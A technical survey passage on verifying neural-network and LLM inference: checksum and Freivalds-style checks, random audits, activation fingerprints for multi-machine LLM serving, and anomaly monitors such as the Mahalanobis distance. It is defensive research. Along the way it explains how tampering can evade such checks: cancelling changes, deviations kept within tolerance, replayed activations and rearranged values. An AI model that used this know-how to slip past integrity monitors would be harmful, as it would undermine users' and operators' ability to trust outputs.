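In Maverick's verification-only mode, the server runs the whole model and sends back the results of its matrix multiplications. The user's computer checks those results and repeats the nonlinear steps. A laptop and a desktop generated tokens from Qwen3-32B 81 to 270 times faster this way than by running the model themselves, although that comparison overstates Maverick's advantage because the model did not fit in either machine's memory. With Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that neither machine could run, they reached 7 to 33 tokens per second. A cryptographic proof gives a similar assurance but is much slower. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, which took 58.8 seconds on a high-end GPU to prove one token of the same model.

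Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the earlier ones, causes a different problem. It produces a table of scores that grows with the square of the prompt's length. A nonlinear step called softmax then replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the row's total. Under Slalom's division of labour, these tables would have to travel to the enclave and back at every layer. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, leave the exponentials on the GPU and check them with an identity. For secret whole numbers a₁, a₂ and so on,

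(e^s₁)^a₁ · (e^s₂)^a₂ · … = e^(a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + …)

The enclave avoids computing exponentials by multiplying the returned values together, taking one logarithm per row and comparing it with the weighted sum of the scores. Both this test and the paper's version of Freivalds' check allow a small tolerance for floating-point rounding.

With 6,000-token prompts, the method produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times faster than a Slalom-style split. With 10,000-token outputs, it was 3.86 to 5.42 times faster than the split and 2.21 to 3.15 times faster than running everything in the enclave, so the split was slower than using the enclave alone.

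### Checksums that locate and correct an error

Freivalds' check can detect an error but not repair it. Algorithm-based fault tolerance, which Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced in 1984 to protect matrix calculations from hardware faults, can do both when only one entry is wrong. It compares the row and column sums of the matrix product with sums that the verifier calculates from the inputs.

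Let X have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product XW has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

To predict the column sums, add the rows of X to get (4, 6) and multiply by W, which gives (62, 72). To predict the row sums, add the columns of W to get 11 and 15 and multiply X by them, which gives 41 and 93. Now suppose the device returns 48 in place of 43:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual sum | Predicted sum |
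|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 48 | 50 | 98 | 93 |
| Actual sum | 67 | 72 | | |
| Predicted sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums of row 2 and column 1 are both 5 too high. The wrong entry is where they cross, and subtracting 5 restores its correct value of 43.

*V-ABFT* (2026) describes a version that needs only row sums. It adds a second sum for each row that weights each entry by its column number. For row 2, this weighted sum is 1·48 + 2·50 = 148, while the prediction is 143. Dividing the weighted discrepancy by the plain one gives 5/5 = 1, so the error is in column 1. The method assumes at most one error per row.

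### Why fixed checksums do not stop an attacker

A plain row checksum is Freivalds' check with r = (1, 1, …, 1). Everyone knows this vector, so an attacker can choose changes that cancel out in the sums. Adding 10 to the top-left and bottom-right entries of the correct product and subtracting 10 from the other two gives the rows (29, 12) and (33, 60). Every entry is now wrong, yet the row sums are still 41 and 93 and the column sums 62 and 72. A random vector such as r = (3, 7) exposes the change, because the first row gives 171 instead of 211.

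Random faults are unlikely to cancel in this way, so fixed checksums work well against them, but an attacker can work out a cancelling pattern for any fixed set of sums. Weighting entries by position detects the pattern above, but changes of 1, −2 and 1 in three neighbouring columns cancel in both the plain and the weighted sum of the row.

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi, 2026) reports a test in which 560 errors of seven types were injected into integer matrix products on a GPU. Three of the types were designed to cancel out, and a published scheme with one checksum per block of the matrix detected none of those. The paper's own system, SProbe, detected all 560 errors using a check like Freivalds', with random values drawn after the GPU had finished the product. SProbe also used a larger set of weighted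 sums to repair up to four errors per row exactly. It flagged rows with eight errors as unrepairable and recomputed the product.

SProbe's random check doesn't protect against a compromised GPU, because it runs on the same GPU as the product it checks and an attacker who controls the chip could disable it. SProbe's results support random checks in general, but to resist tampering the verifier would have to run on a trusted device, as it does in Slalom.

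### Costs and results in current networks

Checking a matrix product with SProbe took 49% as long as computing it for 16,384×16,384 matrices and 11% as long for 65,536×65,536 matrices, since checking time grows more slowly with matrix size than multiplication time. SProbe slowed a medical language model by about 30%, mostly because the prototype had to synchronise with the main processor at every layer. In one short test, SProbe repaired all 30 faults injected into the model, and the output matched the original text. But recomputing the product was faster than repairing it in every configuration Napolean and colleagues measured, 1.3 to 14.5 times faster for square matrices and 17 to 23 times faster when the model processed a single token. Locating an error is therefore most useful for finding a failing chip.

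*FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds checksums into the attention calculation of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This added 13.9% to the calculation's running time on average. In simulations of whole models such as GPT-2 and BERT, detection added 4.7% and correction 9.1%. Keeping several sums for each row covered 92.5% of errors at a rate of one wrong bit in ten million, compared with 48% for ordinary checksums. The method protects the softmax total more loosely. It replaces the total with an approximation if it falls outside its possible range, but a wrong total inside the range passes. This may be acceptable for random faults, because a wrong total rescales a whole row without changing which tokens matter most, but an attacker could exploit this gap.

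In *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025) designed circuitry that checks the whole attention calculation, including softmax, with one checksum. The circuitry increases chip area by 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%, but it detects errors without correcting them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reduces computation by protecting only layers whose output is no larger than their input. Like Mahmoud and colleagues' selective duplication of filters, this approach suits random faults better than deliberate tampering.

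In convolutional networks, *Maintaining Sanity* (2024) combined checksums, an error-correcting code and saved intermediate results. It corrected more than 99.6% of critical faults but increased running time by about 72%. Much of the overhead of such schemes can come from repairing errors that would not have affected the answer. *ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) therefore ignores discrepancies that the network can tolerate. According to *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026), this reduced the overhead by 43.39% compared with traditional checksums. Floating-point checksums need some tolerance for rounding anyway, as *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains. However, a wider tolerance gives an attacker more room to alter activations undetected.

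### Auditing a random sample of inferences

Checking every layer of every inference may be too slow. In some systems, correct arithmetic is also not enough. In the bank example from Huang and colleagues, the payment provider can alter its data before calculating anything. Freivalds' check would confirm that the provider multiplied correctly, but not that it used the right data.

In their attack, the provider trains a substitute for the bank's part of the model, then searches for one fixed change to its data and one to its network that mislead the substitute while keeping the embedding close enough to the genuine one to look normal. The average loss of 34.49 percentage points was measured on four datasets, with the provider tampering with every inference. For card fraud, accuracy fell from 97.97% to 48.64%, about the same as random guessing. Three existing detectors, which look for statistical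 anomalies in the embeddings, caught on average 29.28% of the tampered cases. Their alarms were right 52.53% of the time, compared with 50% for random alarms, since half the test cases were tampered. Those averages imply that the detectors also flagged about 26% of the clean cases.

VeFIA, the defence that Huang and colleagues propose, repeats a secret random sample of the provider's inferences in a protected environment.

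1. Before joint training, an enclave on the provider's machine records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the provider's data. After training, it records a hash of the network's weights.
2. During operation, the provider computes all the embeddings on its own GPU.
3. The bank secretly tells the enclave which inferences to audit. The enclave confirms that the data and weights match their hashes, runs the first layers and passes the result to an independent coordinator, which runs the rest.
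4. The bank compares the audited embeddings with those the provider sent.

On the audited inferences, VeFIA detected every case of tampering and raised no false alarms. The hashes expose changes only to data that existed when the enclave computed the hashes. For a live payment, the enclave would need to record new data before the provider could alter it.

If the provider tampers with a share q of its inferences and the bank audits k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

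P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

This assumes that an audit always recognises tampering. If it does so only with probability d, then dq takes the place of q. For a batch of limited size, Huang and colleagues use the same exact counting formula that applies to SHEATH's randomly chosen filters. The approximate formula gives the number of audits a bank would need:

| Share tampered | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99.99% chance |
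|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 9,206 |
| 1% | 230 | 917 |
| 5.4% | 42 | 166 |
| 10% | 22 | 88 |

VeFIA sets the number of audits so that they finish at the same time as the provider's ordinary inferences, so the bank does not have to wait. It could audit 39.6% of the card-fraud inferences but only 0.35% of those on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, because the convolutional network for images runs slowly in an enclave. Huang and colleagues report a 99.99% chance of detection once the provider tampers with more than 5.4% of inferences. The 5.4% threshold is an average of four, which range from about 0.01% for card fraud to 11.21% for CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 threshold may be too optimistic, since the exact formula gives 16.15%. If the provider tampered with 11.21% of inferences, roughly 52 audits would catch it about 99.8% of the time.

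The design also fails if the coordinator colludes with the provider. To keep the provider's data private from the coordinator, Huang and colleagues add a term to the joint training, which lowers accuracy by 0.51 percentage points. An existing system would need retraining to add this protection, but the sampling does not depend on the protection.

*Seal, Then Sample* applies random audits within a single inference. It always verifies the first and last stages of a language model, along with a random selection of the stages between them. VeFIA samples whole inferences, and an alarm shows that the provider is cheating but not which of the unaudited results are false. VeFIA works best against a provider who cheats often, because the chance of detecting a single altered inference equals the share audited. Even on the card-fraud data, a single false result would go undetected about 60% of the time.

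## Fingerprinting activations when a language model runs on several machines

When several operators run a language model together, it is hard to tell who caused a wrong answer, because any of them may have introduced the error and honest operators pass on the errors they receive. The monitor also can't require activations to match exactly, because honest machines produce slightly different ones for the same input.

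### One prompt, several operators

In a system like Petals, the user's computer sends initial activations h₀ to the first worker. Worker i runs stage Mᵢ, its share of the layers, to compute hᵢ = Mᵢ(hᵢ₋₁). The last worker returns its activations to the user's computer, which picks the next token. The newer program *mesh llm* also splits layers across machines, in proportion to their graphics memory, but only if no single machine can hold the model. *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes* (Cihangiroglu and Nocera, 2026) addresses this kind of system. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists that paper among the works that compare workers' activations with reference values.

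While the workers process the prompt, hᵢ has one row for each prompt token. Afterwards they exchange one row per new token. To relate the new token to earlier ones, each attention layer computes a query from its activations and compares the query with a stored key for every earlier token j. The better the match, the larger the weight wⱼ. The layer then adds up the stored values vⱼ in those proportions:

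output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

If worker 2 falsifies the prompt's activations once, the workers after it store false keys and values. The attention calculation for every later token then uses them, even if worker 2 behaves correctly afterward. Wrong tokens also reach the first worker, because the user's computer feeds each new token back into the chain. A monitor that accepts the stored keys and values and checks only the current step would find every calculation correct. It also has to check the prompt's calculations or recompute the stored keys and values from the beginning.

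### Why honest machines disagree

Language models often use a 16-bit number format called bf16, which stores only seven bits for a number's digits (the mantissa). Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258 and the standard rule rounds it down to 256, both times.
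- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, often thousands, and different GPUs group the terms differently, so their results can differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the grouping can also depend on how many other requests a server is handling, so even the same machine may give different results for the same input. It cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen3 model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always output its most likely token. Software that fixes the order of operations can remove the variation, but only if both sides use the same implementation and type of device.

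*TAO* reports small differences among four types of GPU in 32-bit arithmetic, typically 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per operation, with no systematic growth from early layers to late ones.

Rounding differences are easier to see in bf16. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) generated answers on one GPU, recomputed them on another, and compared the 128 largest activations in the final layer. With an A100 and an RTX 4090, up to 10 of the 128 positions differed, and up to 18 values had a different exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale. With A100s for both steps, the maximums were almost the same, at 10 and 16. The differences remained because generation processes one token at a time, while the check processes all the tokens together. Differences in the mantissas also grew moderately over the course of an answer, since later tokens depend on stored keys and values that already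 contain rounding errors.

### Compact fingerprints

A verifier can rerun the model and compare its activations with the workers', but storing them all takes a lot of space. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer alone produces 8,192 bytes per token. TOPLOC reduces this to about eight bytes. It samples the activations once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 largest, because rounding affects large values less. In a test with 2,000 prompts, 99.5% of the 128 largest values had the same exponent in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

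TOPLOC saves further space by encoding the positions and values as a polynomial. For example, the value 5 at position 1 and the value 9 at position 3 both lie on the line 3 + 2x, so the coefficients 3 and 2 are enough to recover both values. For 128 values, TOPLOC stores 128 two-byte coefficients, plus two bytes that specify how it shortened the positions, for a total of 258 bytes. It uses whole-number arithmetic, so the encoding adds no rounding errors.

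The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, finds the 128 largest activations, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents match, it also compares the mantissas, and it rejects the answer if their mean difference exceeds 10 units or their median difference exceeds 8.

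In honest runs on various GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, even for a short instruction to praise tacos. With the wrong model, at least 125 differed. The thresholds classified every case correctly. For Llama 2 13B, creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token and validating it took 81 milliseconds.

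These tests changed the whole computation, though. Ong and colleagues expect subtle changes to be harder to detect, and a worker who injects a small perturbation may stay within the thresholds. A worker running the final stage could also alter any of the 3,968 activations outside the top 128 undetected, as long as none became large enough to join them.

Activation-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, uses all the activations. The provider and the verifier generate the same random matrix P, which has one column for each of the D activations but only k rows, with k much smaller than D. The provider sends f = Pa, where a is its vector of activations. The verifier computes its own activations â and measures the distance

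d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances between vectors, so a large difference between a and â usually gives a large d. With two activations and one row, P might be (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) give 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5. Changing them to (3.5, 4) gives 5.3, but changing them to (3.8, 3.4) still gives 5. As with Freivalds' check, someone who knows the random numbers can choose a change that leaves the fingerprint the same. With 4,096 activations and eight rows, there are 4,088 independent directions for such a change. To resist injected perturbations, the verifier would have to keep P secret until the worker had sent its activations.

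Karvonen and colleagues were mainly concerned with providers who save money by using fewer bits. When a provider reduced the weights to 4 bits, Activation-DiFR needed only two tokens to reach an AUC (area under the detection curve) above 0.999, calculated only for false-positive rates of up to 1%. Storing only the keys and values in 8 bits is harder to detect. The table gives the fingerprint size, in bytes per token, needed for an AUC of 0.999 in that test.

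| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, both sides on H200 GPUs | 0.312 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both sides on H200 GPUs | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

For the Qwen model, using different GPUs made the required fingerprint about 26 times larger with Activation-DiFR and 57 times larger with TOPLOC. The tolerance also depends partly on which runs one chooses to count as honest. In a related test on output tokens, one widely used software library differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit storage did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that library from their standard set of honest runs, but a network that accepts it would have to tolerate larger differences.

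Both methods require the verifier to rerun the model. If the model is too large for any participant to run alone, a verifier with enough memory for one stage can load the stages in turn. Because the answer already exists, the verifier can process all the tokens together and load each stage only once, instead of once per token. Processing the tokens together often gives three to five times the throughput of generating them. To reduce the work further, the verifier can check a random sample of answers.

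Fingerprints can't prove that the model generated the tokens in an answer. A provider could write any text, run it through the model and submit genuine activations. This matters less in a system like Petals, because the user's own computer picks the tokens.

### A tolerance for each operation

TOPLOC applies the same thresholds to every model, while *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each operation, such as a matrix product or a softmax. *TAO* covers networks with 1,000 to 5,000 operations.

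One way to set the tolerance is to calculate how much error rounding could cause. For a sum of n numbers, the worst-case error is approximately

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

where u, the largest relative error in a single rounding step, is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. If the sum has 4,096 terms of size 1, the bound is about 1. Positive and negative terms may nearly cancel, so an error of 1 could be larger than the correct result. If rounding errors are independent and average out to zero, a tighter bound of about 0.06 holds with a probability of at least 99.93%.

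The second way is to measure how much honest machines differ. In *TAO*, four types of GPU process 50 inputs. For each operation, the system records the distribution of differences between every pair of GPUs, takes the largest value at each percentile and multiplies it by three. For transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

A dispute over a result then proceeds as follows.

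1. Before the service starts, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and the sequence of operations, along with the tolerances.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes a hash of the input and output.
3. A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the results differ by more than the tolerance.
4. The provider divides the operations into consecutive blocks and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
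5. The challenger selects the first block with an output outside the tolerance. The two sides divide that block again, and continue until one operation remains.
6. If the output of that operation exceeds the theoretical bound, the provider loses its deposit. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured tolerance.

If the provider divides the operations in two each time, a dispute takes 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger must do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of running the model once, in addition to the rerun that revealed the problem. Without a dispute, the settings the protocol needs slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%.

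In tests on three networks with 1,000 honest inputs, the measured tolerances caused no false disputes. An attacker who knew the tolerances and spread small changes over many operations never changed the answer to the one they wanted, even when the tolerances were tripled. Against the tighter of the two theoretical bounds, the same kind of attack succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic, but bf16 would need looser tolerances.

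*TAO* assumes that a single provider runs the whole model. If several workers share the model, the first division in a dispute could follow the boundaries between their stages, which would narrow the dispute to one worker.

### Running averages without a rerun

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids rerunning the model, but it is designed for decentralized training, not inference. Several workers hold copies of each stage of the model and process different batches of text. Activations travel forward through the stages, and gradients, which indicate how to change the model to reduce its errors, travel back. Trusted verifier nodes between the stages inspect all the activations and gradients that pass.

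For each stage, the verifier keeps a running average m of the activations. After each training step, it updates the average using h̄ₜ, the mean of the activations from that stage's workers:

mₜ = 0.9·mₜ₋₁ + 0.1·h̄ₜ

Each step moves the average only a tenth of the way toward the new activations. The verifier doesn't need the model's weights to check a worker. It compares the worker's activations with the previous average using four measures, including the average absolute difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign. It flags the worker if any measure is too far from its recent median, and it adjusts the threshold to keep the false-positive rate low, for example below 1%.

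In the main test, 128 workers, arranged as eight copies of a 16-stage chain, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Two of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. Training ran for 5,000 steps, and all workers behaved honestly for the first 1,000 so that the averages could settle.

SENTINEL caught all the malicious workers in 11 of the 12 activation attacks and 91.7% of them in the twelfth. Between 84.6% and 100% of the workers it flagged were malicious. When attackers sent only zeros, the model's final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 11.76 without SENTINEL and 3.81 with it, about the same as in training without an attack. SENTINEL missed four attacks that reversed the signs of gradients, but these did much less damage, leaving final losses of 3.89 to 3.99.

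A running average works less well for inference, where activations depend heavily on the individual prompt. When Shi and colleagues adapted SENTINEL to inference, it rejected 88% of honest runs on Qwen3.8-27B and 71% on Gemma-4-31B, but only 2% on Muse-Glimmer-30B. TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR and the tolerance tests from *TAO* raised no false alarms in the same runs.

### From a wrong answer to the worker responsible

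A mismatch in the final layer shows that something went wrong, but not where. The verifier can look for the source by comparing each worker's output with an honest run of the whole model, or by running a trusted copy of each stage on the input that the worker received. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02, only worker 2 adds a deviation, of 0.01, and each later stage triples any deviation in its input. Worker 3's output then differs from the honest run by 0.03, so the first comparison flags worker 3 even though it ran its stage correctly. The second comparison flags no one, because worker 2's deviation is within the tolerance.

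| Worker | Difference from an honest run | Difference from the correct output for the input received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0 |

If the verifier compared each stage's output with an honest run, it would blame worker 3, the first to exceed the tolerance, even though worker 3 computed its stage correctly. If the verifier instead reran each stage on the input that worker received, worker 3 would pass, but so would worker 2. The verifier would know that the answer was corrupted but not which worker was responsible. If worker 2 had added 0.05 instead, the verifier could have identified it with either comparison.

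Shi and colleagues found that, in practice, deviations within the tolerance allowed for honest workers can still ruin a model's output and leave the worker responsible unidentified.

In SENTINEL, Dolatabadi and colleagues try to protect honest workers from blame for deviations that began upstream. When a verifier flags a worker, it signals the verifiers further down the chain to label any anomalies in the same batch as "tainted by upstream". This works only if the first deviation is large enough to flag. SENTINEL also allows for occasional errors. It bans a worker immediately for a deviation 100 times the threshold, but otherwise only after five violations. It removes one violation from the count after 100 clean steps.

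The verifier needs the full activations to run a stage on the input that stage received, and it cannot recover them from a 258-byte fingerprint. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 24 KiB of activations per token, a record of 2,000 tokens takes about 47 MiB at each boundary between workers. The sender and receiver also need to agree on what passed between them. Otherwise, a worker could submit a fingerprint of the correct activations while sending false ones to its neighbour. Signed activations, as in VeriLLM, can settle a dispute over what was sent.

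### Replaying stages and recomputing the answer

None of the four checks includes a complete procedure for producing a correct answer after the verifier finds a faulty worker. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR only detect a problem, and a dispute under *TAO* ends with a penalty. SENTINEL can replace a tainted gradient with the stored average so that training continues, but an average of other people's activations would be a poor substitute when the model is answering a user.

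The replay that identifies the worker can, however, also serve as the start of a repair.

1. Find the earliest token at which the activations fail the check. *TAO* proposes a similar search for tasks with many steps, so that results before the first bad step remain valid.
2. For that token, replay the stages in order, starting from the last activations known to be correct, and find the first faulty stage.
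3. Assign that stage to another worker, which rebuilds its stored keys and values from the recorded inputs.
4. Recompute that stage and all later ones for the affected token, replacing the false keys and values.
5. Discard all tokens generated from the false activations, along with the keys and values that any stage stored for them, and continue the answer from there.

Suppose a model is split into eight equal stages, one per worker, and worker 3 falsified its activations for the prompt. The first two stages can keep their results, but the other six must process the prompt again, which takes three quarters of the prompt's original computation. The whole answer must then be generated again. If worker 3 first falsified activations while processing the 200th token of the answer, the first 200 tokens can stay and only the later ones need replacing.

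If the network checks an answer only after finishing it, the user may already have read or acted on false text. Checking the activations at every boundary between machines before passing them on would avoid this but delay each token. Recording the activations and checking them later is faster and still allows repair afterwards.

The new answer may not match the one an honest chain would have given the first time. The replacement worker may have different hardware, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *TAO* suggests agreeing in advance on a rule for near-ties. Without that rule, different wording in the new answer is not evidence that the replacement worker has cheated too.

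## Comparing activations with statistics of clean data

Apart from SENTINEL's running averages, every check described so far requires the network's weights or values derived from them. A server that receives activations from a camera may have neither the original image nor the weights of the layers that ran on the camera. It can still compare the activations with a record of what clean inputs usually produce and raise an alarm if they look unusual. This comparison can also expose doctored inputs, which recomputation cannot. But clean activations vary from one input to the next, so the monitor must tolerate that variation too.

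### Mean and standard deviation

The simplest monitor calculates the mean and standard deviation of all the values in a layer and raises an alarm if either falls outside the range found in clean data. Asif and colleagues argue that an attacker could get past such a monitor. They added noise to EdgeCNN's Conv3, again with a standard deviation half that of the layer's values, and measured how the two statistics changed.

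| Share of values with added noise | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8668 | 1.4198 |
| 5% | 0.9109 | 1.4284 |
| 25% | 1.0764 | 1.4746 |
| 50% | 1.2954 | 1.4902 |

The mean rose by 49% and the standard deviation by 5%. Asif and colleagues call both changes minimal, which is fair only for the standard deviation. The mean rose so much because they centred the noise on the layer's own mean μ instead of on zero. Adding this noise to a share q of the values raises the mean to about (1 + q)μ. For q = 0.5, this gives 1.5 × 0.8668 = 1.30, close to the measured value. Noise centred on zero would have left the mean roughly unchanged and raised the standard deviation by about 6%.

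Whether a monitor could detect a rise of 0.43 depends on how much the layer's mean varies among clean images, which Asif and colleagues do not report. The standard deviation of 1.42 measures variation among values within a layer, not variation in the layer's mean between images. Suppose that the means for clean images follow a normal distribution, the attack adds 0.43 to each, and the operator accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate would then be as follows.

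| Standard deviation of the layer's mean among clean images | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 43% |
| 0.4 | 10% |

The attack would therefore be hard to notice only if the means for clean images typically differed by a few tenths. Some variation is likely, since a thin handwritten 1 probably activates the filters less than a broad 8. Weaker attacks are harder to catch because they change the mean less. With noise on 5% of the values, the mean rises by only 0.04, and a detection rate of 98% would require the clean means to have a standard deviation of about 0.01.

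An attacker can also leave both statistics unchanged. Rearranging the activations (0, 0, 2, 4) into (4, 2, 0, 0) changes neither the mean nor the standard deviation, but the next layer receives the strongest response in the wrong place. After adding any kind of noise, the attacker can also shift and rescale the values to restore the original mean and standard deviation. Asif and colleagues include attacks of this type in their threat model. Their sign-inversion attack, however, would be easy to detect from the mean alone, because inverting a random 95% of Conv3's values changes the mean from 0.87 to about −0.78.

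A monitor can record more than two numbers per layer. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes a monitor that compares the histogram of the values entering a layer with the histogram expected for clean images. One of its measures standardises each value, to show how far it is from normal, and adds up the results. But rearranging a layer's values leaves its histogram unchanged too. To detect a rearrangement, a monitor needs statistics on which activations are normally high and which tend to be high together.

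### Distance from the clean average

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a set of activations is from the clean average, allowing for how much each activation normally varies and how they vary together. Suppose a layer has two activations. In clean images, each has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high, the other usually is too. In both (5, 5) and (5, 3), each activation is one standard deviation from its mean, so a monitor with a separate threshold for each activation would treat them alike. Their straight-line distance from the average is also the same, 1.41. But (5, 3) is much more unusual, because one activation is high while the other is low.

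If h is the set of activations, μ the clean average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary individually and together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

For two activations with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of ρ, and deviations a and b from their means, this becomes

D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

For (5, 5), the result is (1 + 1 − 1.6) / 0.36 = 1.11. For (5, 3), it is (1 + 1 + 1.6) / 0.36 = 10. If the clean activations are normally distributed, 57% of clean images are further from the average than (5, 5), but only 0.7% are further than (5, 3).

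Kimin Lee and colleagues used this distance to monitor trained classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018).

1. The defender runs the training images through the network and records the activations of a chosen layer.
2. For each class, such as "cat" or "truck", the defender calculates the average activations.
3. The defender calculates a single covariance matrix for all classes, using each image's deviation from its class average.
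4. For a new input, the monitor measures the distance to every class average and uses the smallest as its score.

The method can also combine scores from several layers.

Earlier monitors measured rarity in other ways, some of which *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reviews. A kernel density score is low if few recorded clean activations lie near the new ones. A Gaussian mixture model describes the clean data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The local dimension is 2 if doubling the radius around a point includes four times as many neighbours, and 3 if it includes eight times as many. Attacked images tended to have a higher local dimension than clean ones.

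Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, investigated why the method works even though one covariance matrix rarely fits all classes. They used the fact that the squared distance is also a sum over principal components, the uncorrelated directions in which clean data vary:

D² = Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

Here, yᵢ is the deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of clean data in that direction. In the two-activation example, the variance is 1.8 in the direction where both activations rise together and 0.2 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. A deviation of the same size therefore counts nine times as much in the second direction.

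Kamoi and Kobayashi applied this analysis to ResNet, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The final features had 512 directions, and the first nine accounted for about 70% of the variance. The classifier got 94.1% of images right using only those nine, compared with 20.5% using only the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detecting images from outside the dataset. When those images were photographs of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.941 for the 503 directions, 0.881 for the first nine, and 0.939 for all 512. Replacing the class averages with one overall average also gave 0.939. The monitor's success therefore came mainly from deviations in directions that the classifier hardly uses. Attacked images also varied more than clean ones in these directions.

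Results vary across attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) tested the Mahalanobis monitor as a baseline on 13 kinds of doctored CIFAR-10 images, with a small ResNet as the protected model. The table shows six of these kinds.

| Change to the input | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| Many small steps guided by the network's gradients (PGD) | 91.3% |
| A patch placed on the image | 86.4% |
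| AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks | 68.9% |
| One pattern added to every image | 66.4% |
| Altered individual pixels | 51.7% |
| Blur | 49.8% |

If half the test images were attacked, random guessing would achieve 50%. Kaul and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, against six attacks. The Mahalanobis monitor's F1-score was between 0.65 and 0.67. A monitor that flagged every image would score 0.67 if half the images were attacked, so there is little reason to use the Mahalanobis monitor on that network. Kaul and colleagues' own detector was more than 95% accurate on 12 of the 13 attacks, but it needs the original image, which a server that receives only activations does not have.

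Applying the Mahalanobis distance directly at a split point can also take too much memory. After layer 20, VGG19 produces 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 values, or 100,352 values, so a full covariance matrix would have about ten billion entries. The defender can first replace each map with its average, which reduces the matrix to 262,144 entries, but the monitor then can't detect tampering that only rearranges values within a map.

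Even a perfect description of clean activations can't be used to detect an attacker who sends a genuine set recorded earlier from another image. All the statistics will be normal, because a clean image produced those values. A trusted machine could find the mismatch by recomputing the layer from the current input. Some monitors, such as the one in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), look for inconsistencies between layers instead of judging each layer on its own, but a server needs access to more than one layer to do this.

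### Allowing for noise on the link

A monitor at a split point has to distinguish tampering from interference on the link. Yousefi and Debroy designed one for the attack described earlier, in which an attacker on the link uses a variational autoencoder to mix genuine activations with a target. Their monitor also uses a variational autoencoder, trained only on clean activations.

For VGG19 split at layer 20, the monitor's autoencoder compresses the 100,352 activations to a code of 128 numbers and then rebuilds them. If h is the received set and hᵣ the rebuilt one, the reconstruction error is

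RE = ‖h − hᵣ‖²

The autoencoder's reconstruction error is usually small for clean activations because the autoencoder has learned their structure. A second measure, the latent shift, is the distance between an activation's code (its representation inside the autoencoder) and the codes expected for clean activations. To make both measures more sensitive, an extra component alters some codes during training, and the autoencoder learns to produce clearly different reconstructions from altered and genuine codes.

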